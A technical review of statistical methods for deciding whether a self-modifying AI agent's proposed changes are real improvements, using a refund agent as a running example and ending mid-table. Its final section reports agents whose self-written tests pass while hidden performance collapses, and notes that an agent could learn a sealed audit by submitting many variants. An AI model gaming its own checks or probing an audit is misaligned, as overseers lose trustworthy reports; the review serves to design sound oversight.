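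The candidate must also stay the same throughout. If the operator uses one set of pairs to choose the best of 20 drafts, the winner's corrected score will be too high for the same reason its simulated score was, and the operator will need fresh pairs to estimate the winner's score. The 50 customers also haven't had time to learn the new rule, so any deployment response will appear only in trials run after adoption.

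### Why a weakly correlated simulator saves little

With plenty of simulated runs, the precision of the corrected estimate depends almost entirely on the variance of the rectifier's differences:

- variance of (real − simulated) = variance of real + variance of simulated − 2 × covariance

The correction helps only if the variance of the difference between real and simulated scores is smaller than the variance of the real scores. This requires the correlation between the two sets of scores to exceed half the ratio of the simulated standard deviation to the real one. For the refund simulator, the correlation is 0.59, above the required 0.35.

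Suppose instead that 45 of the 50 requests succeeded in the simulator and 38 in reality, as before, but the two sets of results had little relation to each other: 34 requests succeeded in both, 11 only in the simulator, 4 only in reality and 1 in neither. The corrected estimate would still be 76%, but its margin would be about 15 points, wider than the 12 points from using the real trials alone.

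Badithela and colleagues observed the same pattern with a robot arm that picked up objects and put them on a plate or in a box. They tested two policies, which are programs that choose the robot's actions. One had learned from 200 demonstrations with a single object, a tomato. The other was π0, a general-purpose model they had trained further on seven objects. They used 60 paired trials in each test and gave partial credit, for example when the robot grasped an object but failed to release it.

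| Test | Correlation | Variance of real scores | Variance of real − simulated | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy trained on a tomato | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | over 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | over 20% |
| π0, three starting positions | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | none |

In the first test, the variances suggest that the correction could have saved nearly half the real trials. It saved fewer, probably partly because an interval that holds without assumptions about the distribution of scores requires more trials.

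The last two rows come from the same robot, policy and simulator. Leaving out the hardest starting position raised the average real score to 0.98, and the remaining variation was too subtle for the simulator to predict. A correlation therefore describes how well a simulator tracks real scores on a particular mix of tasks. A refund simulator may correlate well with reality on a mix of easy and hopeless claims but poorly on the borderline claims that a new rule affects.

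An operator can raise the correlation without more real trials. Badithela and colleagues used the same random seed in both settings and replaced each simulated run with the average of 20 runs from slightly different starting points, so that chance in the simulator would add less to the difference. For refunds, the operator would simulate each paired request 20 times and use the share of successes.

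Control variates, a related method, estimates the relationship between real and simulated scores from the pairs and assumes that the estimated variance is right. In an experiment where a second simulator stood in for reality, the method's intervals contained the true mean less often as the number of simulated runs grew, and a narrow interval is no advantage if it misses the true value more often than its stated error rate.

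### How well video world models predict real robots

Physics simulators take a lot of work to build, so many researchers now evaluate robots in video world models. Such a model learns from recordings to generate the camera images that should follow a robot's action. In a closed-loop evaluation, the robot's policy chooses each next action based on these images, and another model judges from the finished video whether the task succeeded.

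*WorldGym* (Quevedo, Sharma and colleagues, ICLR 2026) reports a high correlation between success in its world model and success on real robots. A summary on the website Paper Notes gives the figures for 17 tasks with ten real trials each. The best policy succeeded in 70.6% of real trials and 67.4% of simulated ones. Of the other two policies, one succeeded in 20.0% of real trials and 23.8% of simulated ones, and the other in 18.5% and 15.5%. The correlation across tasks was 0.78.

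The world model ranked all three policies correctly, but one of them was far ahead. The two weaker policies differed by 8.3 points in the world model and by 1.5 points in reality, a difference too small to confirm with 170 trials of each. An operator judging a small change to one policy is also comparing two policies that perform similarly.

*Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025), an earlier version of the work, reports a more serious problem. The experiment used an ordinary robot simulator, LIBERO, as the reference. The researchers tested a policy that had supplied some of the world model's training data, then added increasing amounts of random noise to the policy's actions.

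| Policy | Success in LIBERO | Success in the world model |
|---|---|---|
| Original, average of four task groups | 66.5% | 42% |
| With the least noise | 9% | 50% |
| With more noise | 6% | 28% |
| With the most noise | 0% | 12% |

Quevedo and colleagues conclude that the world model preserves the ranking of policies, which is true among the noisy ones. However, it underestimated the familiar policy's score and overestimated the scores of the unfamiliar ones. If the original policy were the incumbent and its least noisy version the candidate, the score would rise by about 8 points in simulation but fall by more than 57 in reality. The 8 points are within the experiment's margin of error, and the comparison assumes that both tests used the same mix of tasks. Even so, the world model did not reproduce the collapse of a policy it had not seen in training.

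Later work addresses this problem directly. *ProWorld* (2026) notes that world models can generate successes that would not happen in reality, which inflates success rates and hides failures. To counter this, it adds simulated failures to the training data. Its closed-loop success rates correlated with real ones at 0.95 across three policies and four tasks. *DreamTrue* (2026) found that baseline models tended to show tasks as completed after failed grasps, especially for policies that rarely succeed. Its own model cut the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 points, though the reference was again a simulator.

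The highest correlation, 0.983, comes from *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), which compared six policies over 90 matched sessions. Its world model received each policy's action sequence along with the first image, so the policies apparently did not have to react to generated images. That makes the test easier than a closed-loop evaluation. If the actions came from the real sessions, evaluating a new candidate this way would still require real sessions.

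With prediction-powered inference, the number of real trials an operator can save depends on how well a single candidate's simulated and real scores correlate across tasks. The correlations above are across six policies, and they show that the world model can distinguish good policies from bad ones. But a model could rank all six perfectly and still not predict which requests or objects cause a candidate to fail. Badithela and colleagues list measuring the correlation across tasks for video world models as future work.

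An overall correlation can also hide differences between kinds of failure. In *WorldFailBench* (2026), the model that best matched the reference success rates had a correlation of 0.597 for overall success, 0.456 for planning failures and 0.348 for execution failures. Another model's correlation was 0.353 for planning failures and −0.086 for execution failures. An operator could use a model like the second to test a change in how a robot orders its steps, but not a change in its grip.

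Long episodes add a further difficulty. In *GigaWorld-1*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) had people grade complete simulated episodes on whether the outcome matched reality and on the quality of the video. They found that a world model's value as an evaluator depends more on how well it follows the robot's actions over a long run than on how realistic its images are. Their 324,000 simulated "rollouts" are segments, and each complete episode contains 20 to 30 of them, so the study covers roughly 11,000 to 16,000 episodes.

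*RISE* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trains a policy in a world model for at most two consecutive segments at a time, because errors accumulate. Its success rates on three real tasks were 35 to 45 points higher than those of earlier methods. Short runs were enough for training, but judging whether a whole task succeeds requires running the full sequence of segments.

### Spending real trials where they could change the decision

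In the refund example, the operator sampled real requests from all the agent's work. If the new rule can affect only small claims, which make up a tenth of requests, most of those trials don't test the change. Suppose the operator instead runs all 50 trials on small claims, and the candidate resolves 40 of them, or 80%, with a margin of error of 11 points. The incumbent is known to resolve 20% of small claims, so the candidate's gain on them is 60 points. Its gain across all requests is a tenth of that, or 6 points, with a margin of about 1 point. Fifty trials are enough to establish this gain, provided the operator has confirmed that the two versions act identically on all other requests.

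When there are several candidates, the operator must also decide which of them deserve real trials. Wang and colleagues, who defined Improvement Fidelity, propose a method for this called PIVOT-KG. It tries to reduce regret, the gap between the real gain of the best option and that of the option chosen, with the incumbent always available as an option. The method works as follows:

1. Score every candidate in the cheap simulator.
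2. Use earlier changes, for which both gains are known, to estimate how far the simulated gain is usually off for each kind of candidate, how uncertain that correction is, and how the errors of different candidates are related.
3. For each candidate not yet evaluated accurately, calculate how much an accurate evaluation would be expected to reduce regret, and divide by its cost.
4. Evaluate the candidate with the highest result, running it and the incumbent under matched conditions.
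5. Update the estimates for all candidates, including those with related errors, and repeat from step 3 until the budget runs out.
6. Choose the option with the highest estimated real gain, or keep the incumbent if no candidate is expected to beat it.

Suppose three refund drafts have the following estimated gains after accounting for the simulator's usual error. For simplicity, assume that the errors in these estimates are unrelated and that an accurate evaluation measures the gain exactly.

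| Draft | Expected real gain | Standard deviation | Expected benefit of an accurate evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 points | 1 point | 0.08 points |
| B | 4 points | 4 points | 1.1 points |
| C | −6 points | 3 points | almost 0 |

Without further evidence, the operator would choose A. Evaluating A would probably confirm that choice, and C is very unlikely to overtake it. B could easily turn out better than A, so the method evaluates B first. A rule that always checked the current leader would evaluate A instead, and a rule based only on uncertainty would rate C almost as highly as B.

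Wang and colleagues compared PIVOT-KG with a uniform rule that gives every candidate the same chance of an accurate evaluation. A positive difference below means PIVOT-KG had less regret. The units vary between environments, so figures can only be compared within the same environment.

| Test | Accurate evaluations | Regret, uniform | Regret, PIVOT-KG | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
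| Leduc poker | 2 | 0.046 | 0.009 | 0.036 (0.014 to 0.064) |
| Kuhn poker | 2 | 0.058 | 0.056 | 0.002 (0.000 to 0.006) |
| Melting Pot | 2 | 1.742 | 0.836 | 0.906 (−0.784 to 3.401) |
| Driving, first test | 1 | 0.0492 | 0.0718 | −0.0226 (−0.0439 to −0.0008) |
| Driving, first test | 2 | 0.0422 | 0.0374 | 0.0049 (−0.0088 to 0.0199) |
| Driving, redesigned test | 4 | 0.0435 | 0.0055 | 0.0380 (0.0300 to 0.0474) |

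The clearest success is the redesigned driving test, in the simulator HighwayEnv, with eight candidates and 120 decisions. The researchers designed it after the first driving test and a repeat were both inconclusive at their planned budget of two evaluations. With only one evaluation, the first test favoured the uniform rule. The main test in Melting Pot was inconclusive at its planned budget, and secondary tests there gave conflicting results. The test in a second driving simulator, MetaDrive, was also inconclusive, with an estimated advantage in real gain of 1.89 and an interval from −1.29 to 5.49.

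The large driving result may be partly due to better estimates as well as better targeting. In the earlier driving tests, at least, the uniform rule kept the raw simulated gain for candidates it had not evaluated, while PIVOT-KG corrected it. In poker and Melting Pot, both rules used the same corrections, so those comparisons isolate the effect of choosing which candidates to evaluate.

Evaluating the right candidate does not guarantee a clear answer. Across the poker and Melting Pot decisions, PIVOT-KG evaluated at least one of the candidates critical to the decision 97% of the time, but the noise it assumed in an accurate evaluation was on average 14 times the simulated gap between the two leading candidates. An operator has the same problem when using 50 real trials with a 10-point margin of error to compare two drafts that differ by 1 point. More trials would not be worthwhile in that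 case, since the wrong draft would be only 1 point worse.

The "accurate" evaluations were again simulations. The method also needs a history of changes with known real gains. Wang and colleagues had 12 to 40 earlier decisions, each with several candidates. A company with five past changes can still test where the result could change its choice, but it can't estimate how the errors are related well enough to trust the calculation.

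### Reweighting the incumbent's logs

An operator may be able to evaluate a candidate without a simulator or new trials, from the incumbent's own records. Off-policy evaluation does this by giving more weight to sessions in which the incumbent happened to act as the candidate would. For a session with several actions, the weight is a product:

- weight = product over all actions of (candidate's probability of the action / incumbent's probability of the action)

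Suppose the incumbent pays 5% of small claims at once and sends the rest to a human, while the candidate would pay 90% at once. A logged claim the incumbent paid at once gets a weight of 0.90 / 0.05 = 18, and one it sent to a human gets 0.10 / 0.95, or about 0.1. In 100 logged claims, the five paid at once supply 90% of the total weight. By the usual measure of effective sample size, the 100 claims provide about as much information as six claims handled by the candidate itself.

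Longer sessions make this problem worse because the ratios multiply across steps. If the ratio at each step is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5, then 5,000 logged sessions of eight steps are about as informative as 840 sessions without reweighting, but 5,000 sessions of 20 steps are only about as informative as 58. The operator must also know the probability of every logged action. A language model can phrase the same refusal in thousands of ways, so in practice someone has to group replies into a few kinds of action first.

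Wang and colleagues cite two methods that use such records to protect the incumbent's level of performance. *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, by Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), uses part of the data to find a promising policy, then uses the weights to calculate a lower limit on that policy's performance from the rest. It returns the new policy only if that limit is above a required level, such as the incumbent's performance, and otherwise reports that it found no solution.

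*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, by Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019), restricts the new policy. The operator sets a minimum number of records for each combination of situation and action. If a combination has fewer, the new policy keeps the incumbent's probability of taking that action in that situation. It can change only the other probabilities. The refund agent, for example, could ask its questions in a new order, which the logs cover well, but keep its old rule for paying small claims.

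Both methods suit small adjustments to what an agent already does, and errors in simulated customers don't affect them, because every outcome in their data is real. Both work less well when the candidate acts in new ways. As its behaviour moves away from the incumbent's, a few sessions dominate the first method's weighted average, the lower limit on that average falls, and the method stops approving anything. The second method keeps the incumbent's behaviour where the candidate was supposed to differ. More logged sessions don't help if the incumbent has never taken the action being tested, such as paying a small claim at once.

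The operator can create the missing records by having the incumbent immediately pay a random 5% of small claims, up to a fixed amount. After 1,000 small claims, the logs would contain about 50 immediate payments, which is also the number of real trials in the corrected simulation.

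## Setting the rule for accepting a change

Agents usually draft a change in response to a failure, so the simplest test replays that failure and checks whether the change fixes it. A refund agent could pass this test by paying every claim immediately. A sound rule also has to protect performance on tasks the current version already handles well and account for chance in the results.

### Fixing one failure and breaking something else

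The system described in *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* runs around an ordinary agent and scores its work turn by turn. When progress stalls or a score drops, the agent can write a new rule for itself. The harness then replays recorded sessions with the rule in force: up to three with the same kind of failure, and up to two protected cases. Each session has scores from 0 to 1 for qualities such as task completion and correct use of tools. The harness accepts the rule if it meets two conditions:

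- It raises the targeted score by at least 0.05 in at least one of the failed sessions.
- It does not lower any score by 0.05 or more in any replayed session.

A single loss leads to rejection, however large the gain.

The harness ran with four language models on four sets of tasks, covering everyday apps, command-line work, and airline and retail customer service. The agents proposed 2,306 rules, and the harness accepted 1,244. Replay accounted for 383 of the rejections. In 211 of those (55%), the rule helped with the failure that prompted it but made something else worse, so an operator who checked only the original failure would have accepted it.

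Some of the 211 may have been harmless. The harness replays each session once and compares the result with the score recorded at the time. Five sessions with four scores each give 20 chances for a score to fall. If each score had a 5% chance of falling far enough by luck to cause a rejection, independently of the others, the harness would reject 64% of rules that had no effect. Choosing sessions by their scores also adds a bias, because a session that did well the first time will tend to do slightly worse on a second run, and a failed one slightly better, whatever the rule. An operator can avoid this bias by replaying both the incumbent and the candidate several times and comparing their averages.

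Two protected cases are also too few to catch most side effects. If a rule breaks 5% of the tasks that the incumbent handles well, two randomly chosen cases have a 10% chance of including a broken task. Raising that chance to 95% takes 59 cases. An operator can also pick protected cases for their relevance to the new rule, which the harness does not do. For the refund candidate, the most useful cases are small claims that a human rightly refused and claims just above the limit for immediate payment.

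Average task scores were higher with the harness in all 16 comparisons, but only two of the 95% intervals excluded zero. GPT-5.6 Terra's score rose from 0.701 to 0.723 on the app tasks, and Claude Sonnet 5's rose by 0.032 on retail service. The consistency of the increases suggests a real benefit, but the comparisons are not independent because the four models worked on the same tasks.

That benefit may not come from the acceptance rule, because the researchers did not test a version that adopts every proposed rule immediately. On the command-line tasks, the harness could not replay sessions, so it evaluated rules on later sessions instead. It accepted all 70 proposals, and the scores still rose, though on only ten tasks.

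### When approved rules add up to a loss

Rules that are harmless individually can be harmful together. With GPT-5.6 Luna on the app tasks, the harness improved the average score by 0.017 in the first quarter of the run but lowered it by 0.016 in the last. Over the same period, the number of active rules grew from 13 to 70, and the agent's input per turn rose from 1.5 to 2.5 times that of the agent without the harness. The new rules may have contradicted one another, or the extra text may have distracted the model, but the data do not show which.

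This was the only clear decline among the five configurations with such data. The trend has a p-value of 0.022, but five independent tests would produce at least one result that extreme by chance about 10% of the time. The finding therefore needs to be replicated. GPT-5.6 Terra went from 10 to 47 rules on the same tasks and kept its advantage throughout.

To guard against this problem, the harness replays all its recorded cases under all the active rules, and the rule set fails if any score in any case drops by 0.05 or more. The researchers give three reasons why this re-test could not have caught Luna's decline. The recorded cases come only from sessions in which the harness had diagnosed a failure, while the decline occurred across all tasks. The decline was also a small average loss over many tasks, which can stay below the 0.05 limit in each case. Finally, a replay may not recreate the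 long list of rules that the agent was searching through in live work.

An operator can check for such a decline by comparing the current agent with a much older version on a few hundred fresh tasks, for example after every ten accepted changes. If the older version does better, the operator can remove rules in groups to help find the cause.

### Weighing gains against losses

A rule that forbids every loss would reject a refund change that fixes a hundred requests and breaks one. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* instead sets out when the gains are certain to outweigh the losses. Let Z be the incumbent's failure rate, and call the tasks it handles successfully retained tasks. Then:

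- overall gain = Z × average gain on failed tasks + (1 − Z) × average change on retained tasks

A task that the incumbent fails 30% of the time counts 30% as a failed task and 70% as a retained one.

Suppose the average change on retained tasks, counting rises and falls alike, is at most δ. In the worst case, every change is a loss, so the candidate is certain to be better if:

- Z × average gain on failed tasks > (1 − Z) × δ

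The refund incumbent fails 30% of requests. If the operator lets performance on retained tasks change by up to 5 points, a drop on those tasks could lower overall performance by 0.7 × 5 = 3.5 points. To outweigh that loss, performance on the failed tasks must improve by an average of more than 3.5 / 0.3 ≈ 11.7 points.

The refund candidate raises success on small claims, which make up a tenth of requests, from 20% to 80%. The incumbent fails 80% of these claims, so if they are all equally difficult, the failed tasks contribute 0.1 × 0.8 × 60 = 4.8 points. The candidate passes with a guaranteed gain of 4.8 − 3.5 = 1.3 points. This is much lower than its real gain of 6 points because the rule deducts the full 3.5 points even though nothing got worse.

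This calculation uses exact figures, but an operator has only estimates, so the paper's two-gate rule adds a margin of error to each quantity. With margins of 1 point for the contribution from failed tasks, 2 points for the change on retained tasks and 2 points for the failure rate, the required contribution rises to 1 + 0.72 × 7, or about 6 points. The refund candidate would now fail the rule, although it is a clear improvement.

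The rule also can't accept any change when the incumbent's success rate is above 95.2%. At that rate, the incumbent fails 4.8% of tasks, so a change that fixed every failure would contribute only 4.8 points. With 5 points of allowed change, the rule requires more than 0.952 × 5, which is also about 4.8. If measurement errors take up another 3 points, the limit falls to about 92.4%.

The paper's alternative rule deducts the measured loss on retained tasks, plus a margin of error, instead of the largest allowed loss. For the refund candidate, the measured loss would be zero and the guaranteed gain would be 4.8 points before deducting the margins of error. This rule can accept improvements above the original ceiling, but it requires increasingly precise measurements as the agent approaches a perfect score. The paper proves that, for a given failure rate, the minimum number of test runs needed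 in the worst case at least doubles each time the remaining gap to a perfect score halves.

An experiment with Python data-science problems shows how a cautious rule can block improvement. Three ways of generating changes produced 288 outputs in total, and a rule using 48 test tasks accepted two. When the researchers then ran the candidates repeatedly on other tasks, one that the rule had rejected improved the success rate by at least 5.6 points, with 95% confidence. In the original test, its failed tasks had contributed an estimated 14.6 points, but the lower limit of that estimate was 3.8 points, below the 5 the rule required.

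### How many tasks a test needs

When both versions attempt the same tasks, only the tasks on which their results differ affect the comparison. Let g be the gain the operator wants to detect and d the share of tasks on which the versions disagree. For a two-sided error rate of 5% and an 80% chance of detecting the gain, the approximate number of paired tasks is:

- n = 7.85 × (d − g²) / g²

The factor 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², from the normal distribution.

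| Gain to detect | Versions disagree on 10% of tasks | Versions disagree on 20% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 6 points | 210 | 430 |
| 3 points | 860 | 1,740 |
| 1 point | 7,800 | 15,700 |

Detecting a 3-point gain when the two versions' results differ on 20% of tasks takes about 1,740 paired tasks. Detecting half that gain takes roughly four times as many. Without pairing, distinguishing a 73% success rate from a 70% one would take about 3,550 tasks for each version. The largest task set in the self-healing harness experiments had 168 tasks, with four attempts at each, which helps explain why so few of the intervals in those experiments excluded zero.

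An operator needs to set the number of tasks before the test starts. Someone who checks the score after every hundred tasks and stops at the first favourable result will accept useless changes more often than the stated error rate allows.

### Spending an error budget

An error rate of 5% applies to a single test. If the agent proposes 20 useless changes and each has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. This risk remains even if the operator tests each proposal alone on new tasks, so it is separate from the bias that comes from picking the best of several drafts.

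With exactly 20 tests planned, the operator could allow each an error rate of 0.25% and keep the total below 5%. But a self-modifying agent may go on proposing changes indefinitely. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, deal with this by giving each test a smaller share of a fixed error budget. One of their schedules allows test number k an error rate of:

- budget / (k × (k + 1))

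With a total error budget of 5%, the first test uses a significance level of 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the third 0.42%. These levels never add up to more than 5%, however many tests follow, so the probability of ever accepting a change that is not an improvement is at most 5%, even if earlier results influence later proposals.

The guarantee depends on following a fixed procedure:

1. Use development tasks to choose a candidate.
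2. Freeze the candidate, the incumbent, the scoring method and the test.
3. Reserve this test's share of the budget before seeing any results.
4. Run both versions on fresh tasks, and adopt the candidate only if it passes.
5. Count the share as spent, even if the candidate fails or the test crashes.

Tasks are fresh if the operator draws them after freezing the candidate, so that their results cannot have influenced the choice of candidate. A simulator that generates new customers on demand makes such tasks easy to produce. Wu and colleagues also allow new random draws from a fixed pool, even if some tasks have been drawn before, but the conclusion then applies only to performance on that pool.

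The test for paired results works like testing whether a coin is fair. In the earlier example with 200 matched refund requests, the candidate alone resolved 12 and the incumbent alone resolved 2. If the versions were equally good, each of these 14 requests would be equally likely to favour either version, and the chance of 12 or more favouring the candidate would be 0.65%. With the same data, the candidate would pass as the first or second proposal but not as the third.

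Smaller shares require larger tests, but the increase is gradual. For a 3-point gain with 20% disagreement and an 80% chance of detection:

| Test number | Permitted error | Paired tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 1,740 |
| 2 | 0.83% | 2,320 |
| 10 | 0.045% | 3,830 |
| 100 | 0.0005% | 6,120 |

The choice of test can matter more than the schedule. Wu and colleagues also give a general formula that assumes only that score differences lie between −1 and 1. Under this formula, the first test in the table requires about 22,600 paired tasks.

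### Tests that allow repeated checking

E-values let an operator check the results as often as they like. They use the same betting idea as the intervals for corrected simulator scores. An imaginary gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets a fixed fraction of it on the candidate before each task. If the fraction is one half, the money grows by half when only the candidate succeeds, halves when only the incumbent succeeds, and otherwise stays the same. The e-value is the amount the gambler currently holds. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, the chance that the e-value ever reaches 1/α is at most α. The operator can therefore stop and accept the candidate as soon as the e-value reaches 1/α.

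On the 200 refund requests, the gambler finishes with 1.5¹² × 0.5² ≈ 32, which is above the 20 needed for an error rate of 5% but below the 40 needed for 2.5%. The candidate passed the coin test at 2.5%, so being free to check at any time makes the test harder to pass. However, if the candidate's successes came first, the gambler might have reached 40 earlier, and the operator could have stopped then.

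A confidence sequence does the same for a margin of error. An ordinary 95% interval is valid at one planned sample size. A 95% confidence sequence is wider, but it has a 95% chance of containing the true value at every sample size at once.

Sengupta builds an acceptance gate for agents on confidence sequences. The gate runs the current version and the candidate on the same tasks with matched random seeds, then computes a lower confidence limit on the candidate's gain. To account for the response to deployment, it subtracts a sensitivity factor times the distance between the two versions' reward distributions. The gate accepts the candidate if the result is no lower than a small negative tolerance. Otherwise it keeps the current version, which it may do indefinitely.

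Sengupta's schedule also divides a fixed budget among an unlimited number of tests. He notes that a similar, obvious-looking formula uses 1.69 times the budget, so a nominal 5% would be about 8.5%. Operators who write their own schedule should check that the shares add up to no more than the budget.

A tolerance weakens the guarantee because small losses can add up. With a tolerance of 1 point, each accepted change could make the agent up to 1 point worse, so ten changes could make it up to 10 points worse even if none of the tests made a statistical error. Wu and colleagues, who require a strict improvement, cite earlier research on medical software in which this kind of decline is called bio-creep. An operator who wants a tolerance can limit the total loss by also comparing each candidate with a fixed older version.

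Nobody knows the right sensitivity factor for the deployment correction before customers have responded to the candidate. The correction also grows with the size of the improvement. A candidate that gains 6 points has a reward distribution at least 6 points away from the incumbent's, so a sensitivity factor of 0.5 would remove at least half of that gain. Sengupta says it is an open question whether the combined method controls errors when the agent generates its own proposals. His live software-engineering runs omitted the edit gate because it took too long, so they are not evidence that the gate works.

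### Whether a budget is worth its cost

Wu and colleagues tested their own method on a small numerical problem where they knew the true effect of every change. They ran 2,000 sequences of 40 proposals. A rule based on only eight paired tasks accepted at least one change that was not an improvement in 76.5% of the sequences. The rule with the error budget never accepted such a change, and its final success rate was 77.7%, compared with 75.8% for the eight-task rule. The budgeted rule needed about nine times as many comparisons.

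But testing each proposal with a separate 5% test, and no overall budget, also produced no errors and reached the same success rate with slightly fewer comparisons. The advantage in this experiment came from testing each change properly, not from the budget.

In simulations with weaker effects, the budget reduced the share of sequences with a false acceptance from 3–4% to at most 0.2%. Almost all the false acceptances it prevented were of changes that had no effect. But final performance was lower, because the stricter tests also rejected useful changes.

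A budget therefore makes most sense where a useless change does harm. In the refund agent, one redundant sentence does little harm, but GPT-5.6 Luna's decline suggests that dozens may do more. Wrongly accepting even one payment rule could be expensive. An operator might keep a strict budget for changes to payments and use ordinary tests for changes to wording, as long as the agent cannot decide how a change is classified.

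### Allowing for the gap between test and use

An error budget limits only mistakes about the test score, so it doesn't protect against a simulator that counts every payout as a resolved request. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that such a budget can't fix a badly chosen objective, contaminated test data or a changed evaluator.

Theorem 11 in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* covers one kind of gap, a difference between the mix of tasks in the test and in real use. It gives a lower limit on the expected change in real performance at each step:

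- expected guaranteed gain − 2 × error probability − change in the real task mix − 2 × mismatch

The mismatch is the largest difference between the average scores that any version the agent might adopt would get on the test mix and on the real mix. It is subtracted twice because the test mix could understate the incumbent's score and overstate the candidate's. Suppose the guaranteed gain is 4 points, the error probability 0.5%, the change in the real mix 0.5 points and the mismatch 1 point. The lower limit is 4 − 1 − 0.5 − 2 = 0.5 points. With a mismatch of 1.5 points, the limit falls to −0.5, and the theorem no longer guarantees an improvement.

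The theorem assumes that a version scores the same on each task in the test as in real use, so it does not cover errors such as simulated customers being too cooperative. The same arithmetic would work if the mismatch included such errors, but the result would be as strict as the worst-case bound in Proposition 1, which does not account for errors that cancel.

The paper treats deployment response similarly, by deducting the share of the task mix that changes when the operator adopts the candidate. If new fraudulent claims grow to 5% of requests, the deduction is 5 points. In the earlier example, these claims actually caused a loss of 4 points, so the bound is fairly tight. But the operator has to know an upper limit on the response before releasing the change.

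According to *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026), an operator needs fresh paired evaluations, an error budget that accounts for earlier decisions, and an allowance for the mismatch between evaluation and deployment before treating a proposed successor's score as evidence of improvement in deployment. The operator must justify the allowance separately from the test.

Lu also distinguishes helping an agent find solutions more easily from permitting it to use new ones. In an experiment with small logic programs, feedback from failed attempts cut the average number of checks needed to find a solution from 1,094 to about 10, but the set of solvable problems stayed the same. Permission to edit more parts of the program raised the number of solvable problems from 81 to 2,187. The refund candidate scores higher because it has a new permission to pay small claims without a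 human's approval. A higher score can come from either kind of change, so the acceptance rule should require a separate check of any change to what the agent may do.

The operator can base the allowance for mismatch on the refund agent's four earlier changes to procedure and wording, for which the simulated gain was wrong by at most 2 points. Suppose a new candidate changes only wording and gains 5 points on 1,740 simulated pairs, with the same pattern of disagreement as in the 200 matched requests. At the first test's error rate, the lower limit of the gain is 3.8 points. Subtracting the 2-point allowance leaves 1.8, so the candidate passes, although four cases are weak evidence for the allowance. The operator subtracts the 2 points only once because they are an error in the gain.

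If the candidate changes payment rules, the only comparable case is the automatic payment of claims under $20, for which the simulator was wrong by 11 points. The operator should reject the candidate or test it further. Even unlimited simulated runs would raise the lower limit only to 5 points, which is less than the simulator's 11-point error. Fifty real trials on small claims could settle the question, as they did in the earlier example.

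## Keeping tests and judges independent of the agent that proposes the change

Even a strict acceptance rule offers little protection if the agent controls the scores it uses. The agent controls them directly when it writes its own tests. It can also influence them without anyone intending it when the operator uses one language model to draft the change, play the customers and grade the results.

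### When the agent writes its own tests

An agent that writes tests for its own changes, as programmers usually do, may repeat its mistakes in the tests. For example, a refund agent that adds a rule for small claims can write test requests for it in seconds. But if the agent has misunderstood the refund policy, its tests will contain the same misunderstanding, and the rule will pass.

In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured how far an agent's own tests can drift from its real performance. They had language models write programs that play five Atari video games. In each of ten rounds, each model rewrote both its program and its tests. The researchers also ran the programs in a hidden evaluation under altered conditions, such as a game that sometimes repeats the previous action instead of taking the new one.

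Seven models each produced a final program for each of five games, 35 in total. All 35 scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on the model's own tests, but 15 did worse than random play in the hidden evaluation. Six of those 15 were Pong programs that got the lowest possible score, −21, which is barely below random play's −20.7. The other nine results are more informative. For example, GPT-5.5's Seaquest program got a perfect score on the model's own tests but no points in the hidden evaluation, where random play earns about 68.

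The experiment is hard because the models could not write tests for conditions they did not know about. But a refund agent is in a similar position, because it doesn't know how customers will react to its next rule.

Some models never found a good way to play, and others found one and then lost it. In one run of the game Breakout, the program written by DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached a hidden score of 17.6, fell to 7.5, recovered to 18.1 and finished at 12.2. It passed nearly all of its own tests throughout, so an operator who watched only those tests would have missed the drops in score.

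Stricter rules for self-written tests did not solve the problem. Under one rule, the model could change its tests only by making them harder. Under another, the program had to beat a trivial program. In Breakout, each rule lowered the final hidden score for four of the six models tested. A refund agent could satisfy both rules by writing increasingly hard tests about damaged goods without ever testing a fraudulent claim.

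### A sealed audit

Guo and colleagues' own remedy is the Sealed Exogenous Acceptance Loop (SEAL). The agent keeps its tests for finding bugs, but they no longer decide what takes effect. Instead, software outside the agent's control runs the incumbent and the candidate on hidden cases and compares their scores. SEAL has four conditions:

- The operator fixes the audit's cases and conditions, so the agent can't choose easy ones.
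- The agent sees neither the cases nor the scores, so it can't tailor a change to them.
- The agent learns only whether the audit accepted the change, so the score does not become a new target.
- After a rejection, the incumbent and its tests both stay in force, so the next round does not start from a bad version.

The rule blocks clear losses but does not require a gain. If b is the incumbent's audit score and c the candidate's, the audit accepts the candidate when:

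- c ≥ b − max(δ, ρ × |b|)

Here δ is a fixed allowance and ρ is a fixed fraction of the incumbent's score. With ρ at 5% and a small δ, a refund agent that resolves 76% of audit requests could replace one that resolves 80%. As with any tolerance, such losses can add up, so the operator again needs the comparison with a fixed older version.

In Breakout, the average final score was higher with SEAL than without protection for all six models. Gemini 3 Flash improved most, from 7.9 to 30.0, close to the human reference score of 30.5. In 12 comparisons on three other games, SEAL did better in nine, equally well in two and slightly worse in one. Both ties were in Pong, where two models scored −21 with and without SEAL; an audit can't help a model that never produces a good program to preserve.

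Keeping audit scores secret seems to matter too. When the researchers told the models their audit scores after a rejection, the final result was lower for five models and unchanged for the sixth. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro had the largest drop, from 35.1 to 12.7. But that model's three runs under SEAL spanned about 52 points, so the consistent direction across models is better evidence than the size of any one drop.

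An agent can learn something about the audit even if it sees only whether each change was accepted or rejected. If it submits many variants of one rule, it can learn what passes, since 20 yes-or-no answers can distinguish about a million possibilities. Operators can limit this by capping the number of submissions and replacing the audit cases from time to time.

The main Breakout experiment did not give every method the same number of proposals, so a method might have done better simply by trying more changes. A smaller experiment with four models equalised the number:

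| Rule | Average final score | Average fall from the best score | Average number of rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
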